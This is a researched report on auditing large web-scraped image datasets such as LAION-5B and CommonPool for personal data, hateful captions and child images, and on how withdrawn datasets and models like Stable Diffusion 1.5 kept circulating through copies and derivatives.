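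Besides comparing its LAION images with Re-LAION, the MONET team ran three nudity detectors over the whole collection and removed another 1.19 million images that at least one detector flagged. It also inspected the 100 closest neighbours of each of a few known explicit images and found nothing else harmful. These extra steps mattered most for images from COYO, another large list built from Common Crawl, because the team did not compare those with Re-LAION. A nudity detector can flag an explicit picture of a child, but it does not check the picture against any list of known abuse images.

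## Audits by sampling: hateful content, privacy and consent

Hash matching can find only pictures that somebody has already catalogued. Nobody keeps a catalogue of the insults, résumés and family photographs on the web, so auditors look for them in part of a dataset and estimate how many the rest contains. They can check a small random sample by hand, or run software over a much larger sample and have people check what it flags.

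### What a random sample can show

The size of the sample matters far more than the size of the dataset. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for watermarks, the names or logos that owners print on their pictures. They labelled 955 random CommonPool images by hand and found 106 with a watermark, or 11.1%. When a share $p$ of $n$ random images has some feature, the 95% confidence interval for the whole dataset is roughly

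$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval for the share of images with a watermark is 9% to 13%. If an auditor repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. Fewer than a thousand images are therefore enough to estimate that between 1.2 and 1.7 billion of CommonPool's 12.8 billion entries have a watermark.

Rare things are much harder. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 random entries for passports and finds none. If passports make up a share $p$ of the dataset, the chance of missing them every time is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The largest share that would still produce this result 5% of the time is given by

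$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx0.0003$$

At 95% confidence, the upper limit is 0.03%, or about 3.8 million passports among 12.8 billion entries, though the true number could be zero. Finding none in a sample of 12.8 million entries would lower the limit to about 3,000.

Random sampling would therefore have helped little in Thiel's search for abuse images. A sample of 10,000 LAION-5B entries would almost certainly have contained none of the 3,226 suspected entries he identified, and a sample of 12.8 million would have contained only about seven.

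The formulas also assume that the person or program checking the sample makes no mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested several watermark detectors, and one of them was right 97% of the time on a standard test in which half the pictures had watermarks, but 87% of the time on the CommonPool images. Because 89% of the CommonPool images had no watermark, a program that always answered "no" would have done slightly better. Only 43% of the images the detector flagged had a watermark, and it missed nearly half of the watermarked images. The detectors tended to mistake any writing in a picture for a watermark.

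The watermark score that LAION-5B provides for every entry was also unreliable. When Lee and colleagues checked 1,308 entries by hand, about two-thirds of those scoring above the usual cut-off had no watermark, and about half of the entries that did have one scored below it. A larger sample would have measured these error rates more precisely but would not have reduced them.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

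Hong and colleagues used both software and human checks in their 2025 privacy audit of CommonPool. They audited the same random sample of 12.8 million entries in which they had counted broken links, so each item they found represents about a thousand in the full dataset.

One program extracted text from the images, and Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal information, searched that text and the captions. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, and government identity numbers in several thousand entries. Many of these flags were wrong because Presidio mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers. The auditors therefore used it and keyword searches only to choose what to inspect, and counted only what they confirmed by eye. Their counts should include few false positives but will omit a good deal, including most documents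 in languages other than English.

Hong and colleagues found credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers. One picture showed a child's passport. Another showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, and a few of the documents were fakes whose captions explained how to buy or generate identity numbers. They did not estimate how many identity documents the dataset contains, so the confirmed examples show only that its filters let some through.

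The auditors did produce an estimate for résumés. A search for words such as "curriculum vitae" in the pictures returned 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 had images that were still available. The auditors discarded illegible pages, obvious fakes and pictures of other things, which left 805 résumés. They then looked for each person online and accepted the 168 résumés for which a public profile or news article had the same name and matched on at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year.

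Multiplying by a thousand gives an estimate of 168,000 résumés in the full dataset, with a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The published figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of this range. The auditors widened their intervals because they were calculating several at once, which makes it more likely that at least one will be wrong.

The real number of résumés is probably much higher. The 637 that the auditors could not match to anyone may mostly belong to real people who have a private profile or no profile, and including them would raise the estimate to about 805,000. A search of the captions also found around 14,000 more possible résumés, too many to check. However, these are counts of images, not people, and some people are in the dataset more than once, since 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

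Most of the confirmed résumés included contact details. Some gave a disability, a criminal record, or the birth dates of the applicant's children, and others listed referees' phone numbers. The auditors could date the web addresses of only 70 of the 168 résumés, but most of those were from before 2022. People who posted a résumé then could hardly have expected it to be used to train an image generator.

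### The faces that the blurring missed

CommonPool's makers tried to protect the people in its images. They ran a face detector called SCRFD over the images and recorded a box around each face it found. The download script blurs the area inside each box by default, but users can turn the blurring off or use the boxes to cut the faces out. In the makers' own comparison, SCRFD found 90.5% of faces, while Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, found 93.75%.

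To find out how many faces had escaped, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them it reported a face where SCRFD had found none at all. The auditors looked at every one. They counted 854 pictures of real people, 357 drawings and cartoons, and 234 mistakes by Rekognition. Each image in this sample stands for 128,000 in the dataset:

$$854\times128{,}000\approx109\text{ million}$$

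The interval is 100 to 119 million, and the headline figure is again the lower end. It is a safe minimum because the method cannot find faces that both detectors missed, and it leaves out group pictures in which SCRFD found some faces but not others.

Many of the people in the hundred million unblurred images might be hard to identify. In most of the 854, the face covered less than 400 square pixels (20 by 20). Others were clear portraits. In 52 cases the picture or caption gave a name, and 48 pictures plainly showed a child under 13. Those 48 scale up to about 6 million pictures of young children with visible faces, although an estimate from so few cases is rough.

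| Sought in CommonPool | Entries examined | Confirmed | Estimate for the full dataset | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés matched to a real person | 12.8 million | 168 | 168,000 | 136,000–200,000 |
| Images with human faces and no blurring | 100,000 | 854 | 109 million | 100–119 million |
| Images with watermarks | 955 | 106 | 1.4 billion | 1.2–1.7 billion |

Blurring a face also achieves little when the caption names the person. The auditors found 142 entries that linked a full name to the person's sexual orientation, religion or race. Of these, 139 showed a face, and for 20 of those the dataset had no box marking the area to blur. Some of the information was common knowledge, for example that a man described as a rabbi is Jewish. Many of the other pictures came from news articles, and the people in them had probably agreed to appear in the article but not in a training set.

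Photographs can also contain hidden data, called Exif tags, that record when and where they were taken. The download script extracts and saves these tags. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags, and when Hong and colleagues re-read 5,000 of them, 28.6% had an exact latitude and longitude. If that share holds for the rest, about 29 million CommonPool images had precise coordinates. Roughly 6% of the images with exact coordinates also had someone's full name in their tags.

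To confirm all this, the auditors had to look up job applicants by name, which intruded further on those people. The ethics board at the auditors' university did not regard the work as research on human subjects, because the data came from the web. Hong and colleagues still kept the images on a secure server and added false details to their published examples so that readers could not find the originals.

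### Does a larger dataset contain more hate?

Captions are easier to audit than images because they are stored in the dataset itself and don't disappear when a website closes. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) used captions to test the common belief in the field that the faults of web data matter less as a dataset grows. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They took 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en.

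A program called pysentimiento then gave every caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful language, language aimed at a particular person or group, and aggression. A caption failed if any score was above 0.5. The failure rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M (95% interval 0.292% to 0.304%) and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en (0.341% to 0.347%).

The paper's summary reports that hateful content increased by nearly 12%. This figure deliberately compares the top of the lower range with the bottom of the higher one:

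$$\frac{0.341-0.304}{0.304}\approx12\%$$

The two central estimates differ by 15%. Both percentages are relative, and in absolute terms the larger dataset had about one more failing caption in every 2,200.

The difference is too large to be an accident of sampling. Within each dataset, failure rates varied between files about as much as chance would produce, which suggests that LAION had shuffled the entries well. But an auditor who extrapolated from LAION-400M alone would have underestimated the number of failing captions in LAION-2B-en. Even the top of the LAION-400M range predicts only 7.1 million, while LAION-2B-en's own sample indicates at least 7.9 million. A random sample supports conclusions about the collection it came from, but the next collection from the same source may be different.

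It is less clear whether size caused the increase. Birhane and colleagues conclude that "scale exacerbates hateful content", but they note that LAION had lowered its caption filter's minimum CLIP score from 0.3 for the smaller dataset to 0.28 for the larger. They also suggest that LAION may have drawn on poorer parts of Common Crawl as it expanded. Because the datasets differ in both size and filtering, comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. A recount using only the LAION-2B-en pairs that scored at least 0.3 would have been a useful check.

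It is also unclear what pysentimiento mistakes for hate. Its developers trained it to detect misogyny and racism. One of the paper's two examples, a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, scored 0.90 for hatefulness. The other, "slave punished by angry blond mistress", scored 0.97 and reads like a description of pornography. Some people would call both hateful, while others would call the first a hostile political claim and the second a sexual fantasy. Birhane and colleagues also note that nobody had tested how the program handles different varieties of English. Earlier researchers had found that similar classifiers were more likely to label tweets in African American English as abusive.

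Such errors matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. If the program wrongly failed one harmless caption in a thousand, those errors would make up about a third of all the failures in LAION-400M. The confidence intervals don't reflect these errors. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable than either rate, because the same program scored both and many of its errors should cancel out. Errors could explain the whole increase only if the larger dataset had proportionally more of the harmless text that the program wrongly fails, such as political headlines.

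The study also found a gap in LAION's safety filter, which checks only images. Among entries that the filter rated safe, 0.24% had a caption that scored above 0.5 for hatefulness. The rate was about 6% among entries it rated unsafe, but there were far fewer of those. On these figures, roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions in LAION-2B-en accompanied pictures that the filter would have kept. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women, although the pictures were inoffensive.

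### Photographs of Brazilian and Australian children

For Human Rights Watch (2024), the researcher Hye Jung Han searched LAION-5B for identifiable children rather than taking a random sample. She reported in June 2024 on 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190, from every Australian state and territory. Many of the photographs showed more than one child, and the organisation later put the totals at 358 Brazilian and 362 Australian children.

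One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool in Perth. In a Brazilian case, the caption and the photograph's embedded data revealed the names of a two-year-old and her newborn sister, and the hospital where the baby was born. Many of the pictures came from family blogs or school websites and did not turn up in an ordinary web search. One was a still from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of YouTube's search results.

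Each report stated that the organisation had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, which is fewer than 5,850 entries. According to Just Security's *Children’s Personal Photos Are Powering AI Exploitation*, an article about the same research, one early search found 41 photographs of children among 600 images. That proportion, about 7%, can't be applied to the whole of LAION-5B to give 400 million images of identifiable children, because neither the article nor the reports describe the 600 images as a random selection, and a person looking for children will naturally search where they are likely to be. Human Rights Watch is surely right that it found only some of these images, but its evidence can't be used to estimate how many others there are. Hong and colleagues' random sample of a different dataset is a better guide to how common such pictures are on the web.

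LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them, but disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim. Researchers had by then extracted near-identical copies of some training pictures from Stable Diffusion, though none showing these children. In August 2024 LAION wrote that "only a part" of the 399 links it had received from Human Rights Watch contained private information, and that many others contained nothing it could confirm as sensitive. It still removed every matching link as a precaution.

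LAION did not say how many links it doubted or what it counted as private. It and Human Rights Watch may have been applying different standards. Human Rights Watch considered a child's face in a training set without consent a violation in itself, whereas LAION may have been looking for names and places. If so, they could have reached different counts of problem photographs even if they agreed on what each one showed.

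In *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024), Human Rights Watch welcomed the removal and said that the children's photographs had been used to train models that people used to make sexual deepfakes of other children. The searches show that the photographs were in the list, but not that those models were trained on them, because developers trained on selected parts of the list and nobody traced a particular picture to a particular model.

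### How owners say no

The children and their parents had no chance to refuse in advance, but website owners and photographers have ways to do so. Lee and colleagues examined CommonPool entries with English captions to see how often owners and photographers had refused and whether anyone had heeded them.

The researchers first looked for copyright notices in the captions, the text inside the images and the Exif tags. In a version of CommonPool one-hundredth the size of the original, 1.22 million images had at least one notice, which implies about 122 million in the full dataset. Nearly 90% of these notices were in the Exif tags, and hardly any image had a notice in more than one place. Searching only the captions would have missed more than 90% of the notices.

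A copyright notice or watermark does not necessarily mean that a photographer refuses reuse, however. Copyright applies with or without a notice, and a photographer who is happy for others to reuse a picture may still want to sign it. Websites' terms of service are more explicit. Lee and colleagues read the terms of the 50 domains that supplied the most images, which together accounted for about 45% of the sample. They found that 60% of the images from those domains, or 27% of the whole sample, came from sites that prohibit scraping, the automatic copying of content in bulk. The terms for images from other domains are unknown.

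The answer is uncertain even for the top 50, because CommonPool records the address of the image file but not of the page where it appeared. Many websites keep their pictures on rented storage, so an image from a photographer's site may have an Amazon address, and Amazon's terms don't show what the photographer allows. Lee and colleagues recommend that datasets include the page address, which would take their makers little effort.

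A site's robots.txt file is the clearest signal, since it can specify by name which bots may crawl the site. The researchers could obtain these files for 1.13 million images from the top domains. Of these images, 48% came from hosts that completely barred GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, while fewer than 2% came from hosts that completely barred all bots. The owners who barred GPTBot evidently objected to AI companies but generally accepted search engines.

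This distinction fails when somebody downloads CommonPool. The download script doesn't identify itself as GPTBot or any other AI crawler, so a ban on named bots doesn't cover it, even if the user is about to train a model. It also doesn't check robots.txt. According to Hong and colleagues, one of the tool's developers said that doing so was impractical. The script does obey a tag that websites can attach to each image, and these tags blocked 51,000 downloads in the researchers' sample. A website owner who has already banned AI crawlers in robots.txt would have to tag every image as well.

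More than 300,000 of the 1.13 million images came from hosts that now completely bar Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys such bans, so Lee and colleagues infer that the owners added the bans after it had saved their pages. CommonPool still links to those images.

Only the picture's owner or whoever runs the website can use these signals, so someone who merely appears in the picture, such as a guest in a wedding photograph, can't use any of them.

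### Opting out of an unknown dataset

People in the pictures can ask for removal afterwards. LAION took requests directly. For CommonPool, Hugging Face works with Spawning, a company that lets people search for their data and have it removed. But people first have to suspect that their picture is in a dataset they have probably never heard of. Hong and colleagues argue that this makes opting out nearly meaningless. A three-year-old cannot file a request, and the parents of the boys in Perth could not have found the photograph through a search engine.

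LAION responded to this criticism by telling Human Rights Watch that the children and their guardians should have the photographs taken off the web, because this was the most effective protection against misuse. It also pointed people to its search tool. It has argued that a small nonprofit cannot fix everything on the internet, and that for datasets "an open approach is the most effective and safe one", because anyone can inspect an open dataset and report problems.

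The last argument is the strongest, and LAION's critics largely accept it. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could do its research only because LAION-5B was open, and Birhane and colleagues had argued for open datasets since their 2021 audit. But openness mainly helps people who have the time and skill to search billions of entries. Openness helped 720 children because a researcher happened to look for Brazilians and Australians, but it didn't help children from countries she did not search for.

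LAION's other answers are weaker. Parents who don't know about the dataset have no reason to take a picture off the web, and removing it doesn't affect existing copies or models already trained on it. The search tool is no longer online, and when it was, strangers could also use it to look for people.

Telling people that a dataset includes their data would solve part of the problem. A dataset's makers usually have no way to contact the person in a photograph, but most résumés include an email address or a phone number. Software that finds résumés accurately enough to count them could also help the makers notify the applicants or leave the résumés out.

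Lee and colleagues would reverse the rule, so that builders could use a picture only if its owner had agreed to AI training. People would then not need to discover a dataset to stay out of it. However, builders would lose most of the dataset, because very few web pages contain any statement about AI training.

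## What happened to the copies and to the trained models

The owner of a dataset can stop distributing it but cannot recall the copies that other people have made. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined 946 papers citing DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) to measure what a withdrawal achieves. LFW is a face recognition test that appeared in 2007, and its makers had not withdrawn it.

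### How often researchers used the withdrawn face datasets

The three Princeton researchers started from a list of 54 datasets for recognising faces and people. They picked LFW because it was heavily cited, and the other two because they were the most cited of the withdrawn datasets. For each one, they listed the derivatives they could find, including models that others had trained on the images. They then used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to collect the papers that cited the dataset or a derivative. Peng read a sample of these papers and recorded whether each had used the data and, if so, which version.

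| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the dataset or a derivative | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Derivative datasets found | 8 | 7 | 20 |

More than half of the sampled DukeMTMC and LFW papers mentioned the data without using it, so counting every citation as a use would have made the total far too high.

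MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative appeared 54 times in sampled papers from 2020, the year after Microsoft took the dataset down. DukeMTMC appeared 73 times. The samples covered about a fifth of the citing papers, which suggests totals of roughly 275 and 370. Peng and colleagues treat their figures as minimums because they kept finding papers that used derivatives missing from their list. They also could not see most use outside published research.

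In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team had earlier counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC and appeared after the takedown, some of them at the field's most prestigious conferences. At least 116 of the 135 used a derivative of the dataset.

Some of this research was probably under way before the withdrawals, since a paper that appears in early 2020 can describe experiments from the previous spring. Such work is unlikely to account for most of a whole year's use. The withdrawals may have prevented even more use of the datasets, but the study cannot measure that.

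A withdrawal can work by making the data unavailable or by persuading researchers not to use it. Peng and colleagues found that the withdrawals of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC did neither very well. In 2021 anyone could still download the original MS-Celeb-1M from Academic Torrents or the Internet Archive, and five derivatives containing its images were available elsewhere. For DukeMTMC, the team found two such derivatives but no copy of the original, although VentureBeat had reported that full copies were still available.

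Neither dataset's website gave users a reason to stop using their copies. The MS-Celeb-1M site contained only filler text, and the DukeMTMC address returned an error. Carlo Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, which computer vision researchers in other countries were unlikely to read. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M had forbidden users to pass on the dataset or anything derived from it, but the licence disappeared with the website.

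Peng and colleagues call both withdrawals retractions, but neither owner had asked users to delete their copies. The study therefore provides good evidence about quiet withdrawals but little about explicit deletion requests like the one for Tiny Images, which might have worked better.

Reviewers could have rejected the papers, but they would first have had to identify the dataset each one used, which is hard. The Princeton team tried to identify the datasets behind 446 citations and failed in 42 cases. None of the 38 datasets in that part of the study had a permanent identifier, and five had no name.

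### Cleaned versions and pretrained models

MS-Celeb-1M contained many photographs filed under the wrong person, so other groups soon published cleaned versions, which made up five of its eight derivatives. Peng and colleagues name three that were free to download: MS1M-IBUG, MS1M-ArcFace and MS1M-RetinaFace. Developers would generally prefer one of these to Microsoft's original because the labels were more reliable and the cleaning was already done. Many users therefore no longer needed the version that Microsoft removed when it closed the dataset's website.

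The group at Imperial College London that offered a cleaned subset for a 2019 contest had also detected and aligned the faces, and it supplied models trained on them. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* used this version to study a possible harm, that being in a training set makes a person easier to identify. The researchers chose the Imperial data because they wanted conditions close to those of a commercial system.

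DukeMTMC also spread through a derivative dataset. The original was a benchmark for tracking people from camera to camera. Another group created DukeMTMC-ReID by using the original's annotations to crop pedestrians from the video frames, apparently without any manual work. As a re-identification benchmark, it became far more popular than the original. Tomasi's team had no say in this because it had never asked people to contact it before making something new from the footage.

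Work on fairness also kept some of the photographs in use. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists two collections, RFW and BUPT Faces, that researchers made from MS-Celeb-1M to study how well face recognition works for different groups. Other researchers inferred the gender and nationality of people in MS-Celeb-1M from their biographies. Harvey's page on MegaFace describes how a Madrid group used that dataset in 2019 to build DiveFace, which was meant for training less biased systems. These aims are respectable, but each project added information about people who had not agreed to be in the parent dataset, or gave other researchers a new reason to download their pictures.

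Many people used models trained on the photographs but never the photographs themselves. Training a face recognition model takes a lot of computing power, so people who have done it often share the result. Others can use this pretrained model as it is, or train it a little further for a new task. Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that offered models pretrained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still available in 2021. Harvey's count had left out people who used only these models, though they also benefited from the images. Researchers who used only NudeNet's classifier likewise benefited from the images it was trained on.

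Restrictions on the use of data often did not carry over to the models trained on it. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, yet 18 of the 21 projects released their models under licences that permitted commercial use. The Princeton team also looked at 14 online discussions of whether a company may use a model pretrained on non-commercial data. One participant wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences do not apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit that distributes models pretrained on ImageNet, said its lawyers thought such models might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use" but would give no official answer. Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it shows how a company could, without ever agreeing to the licence, come to rely on data it was not allowed to use.

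The most recent count is for 10 December 2022, when *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M. The paper compares this with the 21 projects found by the Princeton study, but the comparison is doubtful evidence of a fall in use because the two studies searched differently. The Princeton team traced specific kinds of pretrained model, while the later paper relied on a Google search for the dataset's name and "GitHub". That search could easily miss projects that used a derivative such as MS1M-ArcFace without naming the original dataset. The paper also states that MS-Celeb-1M was no longer publicly available anywhere, which the Princeton team had shown to be wrong a year earlier.

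Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026. There are only individual examples, such as the MONET team, which still had the old LAION-5B list in 2026.

### Why CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 outlived Tiny Images

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the best-known datasets derived from Tiny Images. Each contains 60,000 of its pictures, sorted into 10 categories in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Students and researchers use them constantly because they are small enough to train a model on quickly and thousands of earlier results are available for comparison.

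MIT's withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images did not directly affect CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which were drawn from it. A group in Toronto had made both collections and distributed them as separate files, so they stayed online when MIT removed the larger dataset. The complaint about slurs did not apply to them either, because people had chosen the CIFAR categories, such as "truck" and "frog", and checked the pictures by hand. Each collection was also small enough to inspect.

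The complaint about consent, however, applies to CIFAR-100, which has 600 pictures in each of its categories for babies, boys, girls, men and women. These 3,000 pictures were collected in the same way as the ones MIT withdrew, and the people in them had no more say than anyone else in Tiny Images. Few of them would be recognisable at 32 by 32 pixels, which is probably one reason this has attracted little attention. Replacing the five categories would also mean that new results could not be compared with any earlier ones.

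### Who made Stable Diffusion 1.5

Developers of image generators usually keep the training images and release only the model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the best documented case, but even there it takes some effort to establish who was responsible.

TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that researchers at LMU Munich and Heidelberg developed the technique underlying Stable Diffusion, and that the 1.x, 2.x and later SDXL models were all trained on subsets of LAION-5B. According to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, by Bird & Bird, the law firm that defended Stability AI, a group at LMU released the first version in August 2022. Stability AI (2023) described a larger role for itself to the US Congress, writing that it had "collaborated with research partners" to release Stable Diffusion.

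Runway, a New York company, then made version 1.5. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that Stability AI had paid for the computing power used to produce the dataset and train the model.

Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* states that version 1.5 began with the weights, or internal numbers, of version 1.2. Runway then trained the model for another 595,000 steps on a part of the LAION data that a program had selected for attractive pictures. Whatever version 1.2 had learned from its own training data therefore carried over into version 1.5, even if the later selection happened to leave out the worst images. Developers used different parts of the LAION-5B list, and a small, carefully chosen part might contain no abuse images, so IEEE Spectrum goes too far when it states that every model trained on LAION-5B had learned from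 such images.

Responding to the Stanford report, Stability AI pointed to Runway and told 404 Media that it had adjusted its own models after training "to mitigate residual behaviors" and hosted only versions with filters for unsafe requests and images. Those filters run on the company's servers, so people who have downloaded the weights can run the model without them. Most of the concern was about these users.

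Stability AI's promise about training data is similarly limited. The company says on its *Stable Safety* page that it filters the training data "in versions of Stable Diffusion developed exclusively by Stability AI", which excludes version 1.5.

Stability AI had changed the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion about a year before the Stanford report. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Emad Mostaque, the company's founder. He thought an open model should not learn about both children and sexual content, so developers had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" (not safe for work) pictures. The company removed the sexual pictures, which angered some users.

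Stability AI relaxed the filter for version 2.1. According to Microsoft Foundry's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page, it trained the model for 55,000 steps with the limit for LAION's unsafe-image score set at 0.1, then for another 155,000 steps with the limit at 0.98. Raising the limit meant excluding only images the detector scored as almost certainly unsafe, rather than any it scored as even slightly suspicious. Both versions had "filtered" training data, but with very different levels of protection.

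### Removed in August 2024 and back within days

Thiel wanted platforms to stop distributing models like version 1.5. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, quote his view that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", particularly versions that people often use to make abusive images and that have no safeguards. He singled out Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI pornography. Thiel did not expect this to eliminate the model, but wanted to push it into less visible parts of the internet, where fewer people would come across it. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said more bluntly that "We can't take that back."

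Hugging Face kept offering version 1.5 for another eight months. People downloaded it more than six million times in the last of those months, making it the most popular image generator on the site, according to figures a data scientist gave IEEE Spectrum. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, and LAION released its cleaned dataset the next day.

Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", in a statement quoted by ABC News. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher, had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still public. The safety specialists writing in IEEE Spectrum had asked Hugging Face similar questions, and they claimed the removal as a triumph. Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down.

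The critics' account seems more likely than not. Companies do not often retire a model with six million downloads a month without naming a replacement or giving users notice, and Runway had only just received the questions. It is still quite possible that Runway had stopped maintaining the model, which was two years old. Either way, users could not have learned from Runway's stated reason that something was wrong with the training data.

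By 7 September a community account had put the model back on Hugging Face. In April 2025, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page described the account's contents as "legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models" and showed 3.77 million downloads. A companion model for filling in missing parts of a picture had 3.31 million. The page gives no period for these figures, but Hugging Face normally counts downloads over the previous month. One company's servers can fetch the same model repeatedly, so the figures don't measure how many people used it. They show that the model was still in heavy use seven months after Runway withdrew it.

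There is no download figure from 2026, but the model is still easy to find. One copy on Hugging Face carries a warning that it is a mirror of Runway's deprecated page and is unaffiliated with the company. Another, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, is described as a way to keep an old model available for testing. Other versions are made for particular hardware and software, such as the one for Apple's chips whose model card describes the training, and OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*. Civitai hosted hundreds of models derived from version 1.5 when IEEE Spectrum asked about them in 2024. The company replied that it did not know what data Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

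Rebecca Portnoff, head of data science at Thorn, suggested to O'Brien and Hadero that platforms could track harmful models by their hashes, as they already do with abuse images. The archived copy contains one file identical to Runway's upload and another that stores the same weights at lower precision. A list of cryptographic hashes would match only the first, although the two produce almost the same pictures. It would also miss the hundreds of derived models, because further training changes the weights.

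Stability AI's pages for versions 2 and 2.1 later disappeared from Hugging Face too, without a public explanation, and users again pointed one another to copies. These versions had cleaner training data than the model that worried Thiel most, but they are now a little harder to get from an official source. That earlier model is available from a heavily used unofficial page.

### Imagen, Midjourney and the lack of retraining

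Google trained the first version of Imagen, its image generator, partly on LAION-400M and partly on internal data. The developers examined LAION-400M and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and in 2022 Google decided not to make the model public. After the Stanford report, Google told 404 Media that no later version of Imagen had used any LAION dataset.

Google kept the weights, so there were no outside copies to track down, which is an advantage over Stable Diffusion. But outsiders have to rely on Google's account of what the later versions were trained on. Google's audit also led it to withhold a model rather than repair one.

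Much less is known about Midjourney, another popular image generator. ABC News names the company as a LAION user, but it is not known to have explained which of its models it trained on which parts of the data, or what it did after December 2023. Midjourney offers its generator as an online service and does not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has retrained its models.

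No developer is publicly known to have retrained or deleted a model because somebody withdrew a dataset. In the closest cases, Google shelved Imagen and Stability AI changed the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, but both did so more than a year before LAION took its list offline. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 afterwards, but it gave a different reason and did not offer a retrained version. Companies have deleted models under orders from US regulators, but the known cases involved data the companies had collected themselves.

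Developers have changed how they prepare data for new models. In *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report from Thorn, Google says it matches training images against hashes of known abuse material. Mistral AI says it first removes all nudity, partly so that its staff do not have to look at the pictures. Anthropic was still setting up its hash matching. Thorn did not check these statements. Even if they are all accurate, screening data for new models does not change the models already trained.

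### Why deleting the data does not change the model

An image generator like Stable Diffusion learns by repairing damaged pictures. During training, software takes a picture, adds random noise to it, and has the model predict the noise. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction better, and moves on to another picture. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps and $x_t$ for the next picture, one step is roughly

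$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t;x_t)$$

Here $L$ measures how wrong the prediction was, $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which to change each weight, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the change. In practice, the software processes many pictures at each step. When training ends, the developer has a file of weights that no longer depends on the stored pictures, so deleting a picture does not change the file.

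The developer also cannot simply undo the training step at which the picture appeared, because that step altered the weights and so slightly changed every later step. The sure way to get a model that never learned from the picture is to train again without it. *NEVIS'22* (2022) introduces a test made of about a hundred older vision tasks, leaving out datasets that its makers knew had been withdrawn. It also raises the question of what to do when a system that keeps learning for years has already absorbed a dataset that its owner later withdraws. Its makers promised to remove such a dataset from the test, but had no method for removing it from the system.

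A trained model's weights usually hold general patterns rather than copies of the training images, though researchers have measured some exceptions. An English judge ruled in November 2025 that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not infringing copies of the photographs it was trained on, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

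Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for training pictures that Stable Diffusion could reproduce. They took the captions of the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the training data and generated hundreds of images from each caption, starting each image from different random noise. If many of the results for a caption are nearly the same despite the different noise, the model has probably memorised something. The researchers therefore used software to find groups of near-identical results and compared those with the original picture. They recovered 94 close copies by their strictest test.

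That is fewer than one in 3,000, even among the pictures most likely to be memorised, so an ordinary photograph that appears once is presumably at much lower risk. The figure is still a minimum, because other prompts might have recovered more pictures. The researchers also extracted training pictures from Imagen, but could not print them because Google had not published the training data. Google's decision to keep the model private, though made for other reasons, therefore also protected the people and photographers behind those pictures.

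Repetition matters because each appearance of a picture pushes the model's weights in the same direction. Thiel worried about repeated abuse images for this reason, although nobody has shown that a model memorised one.

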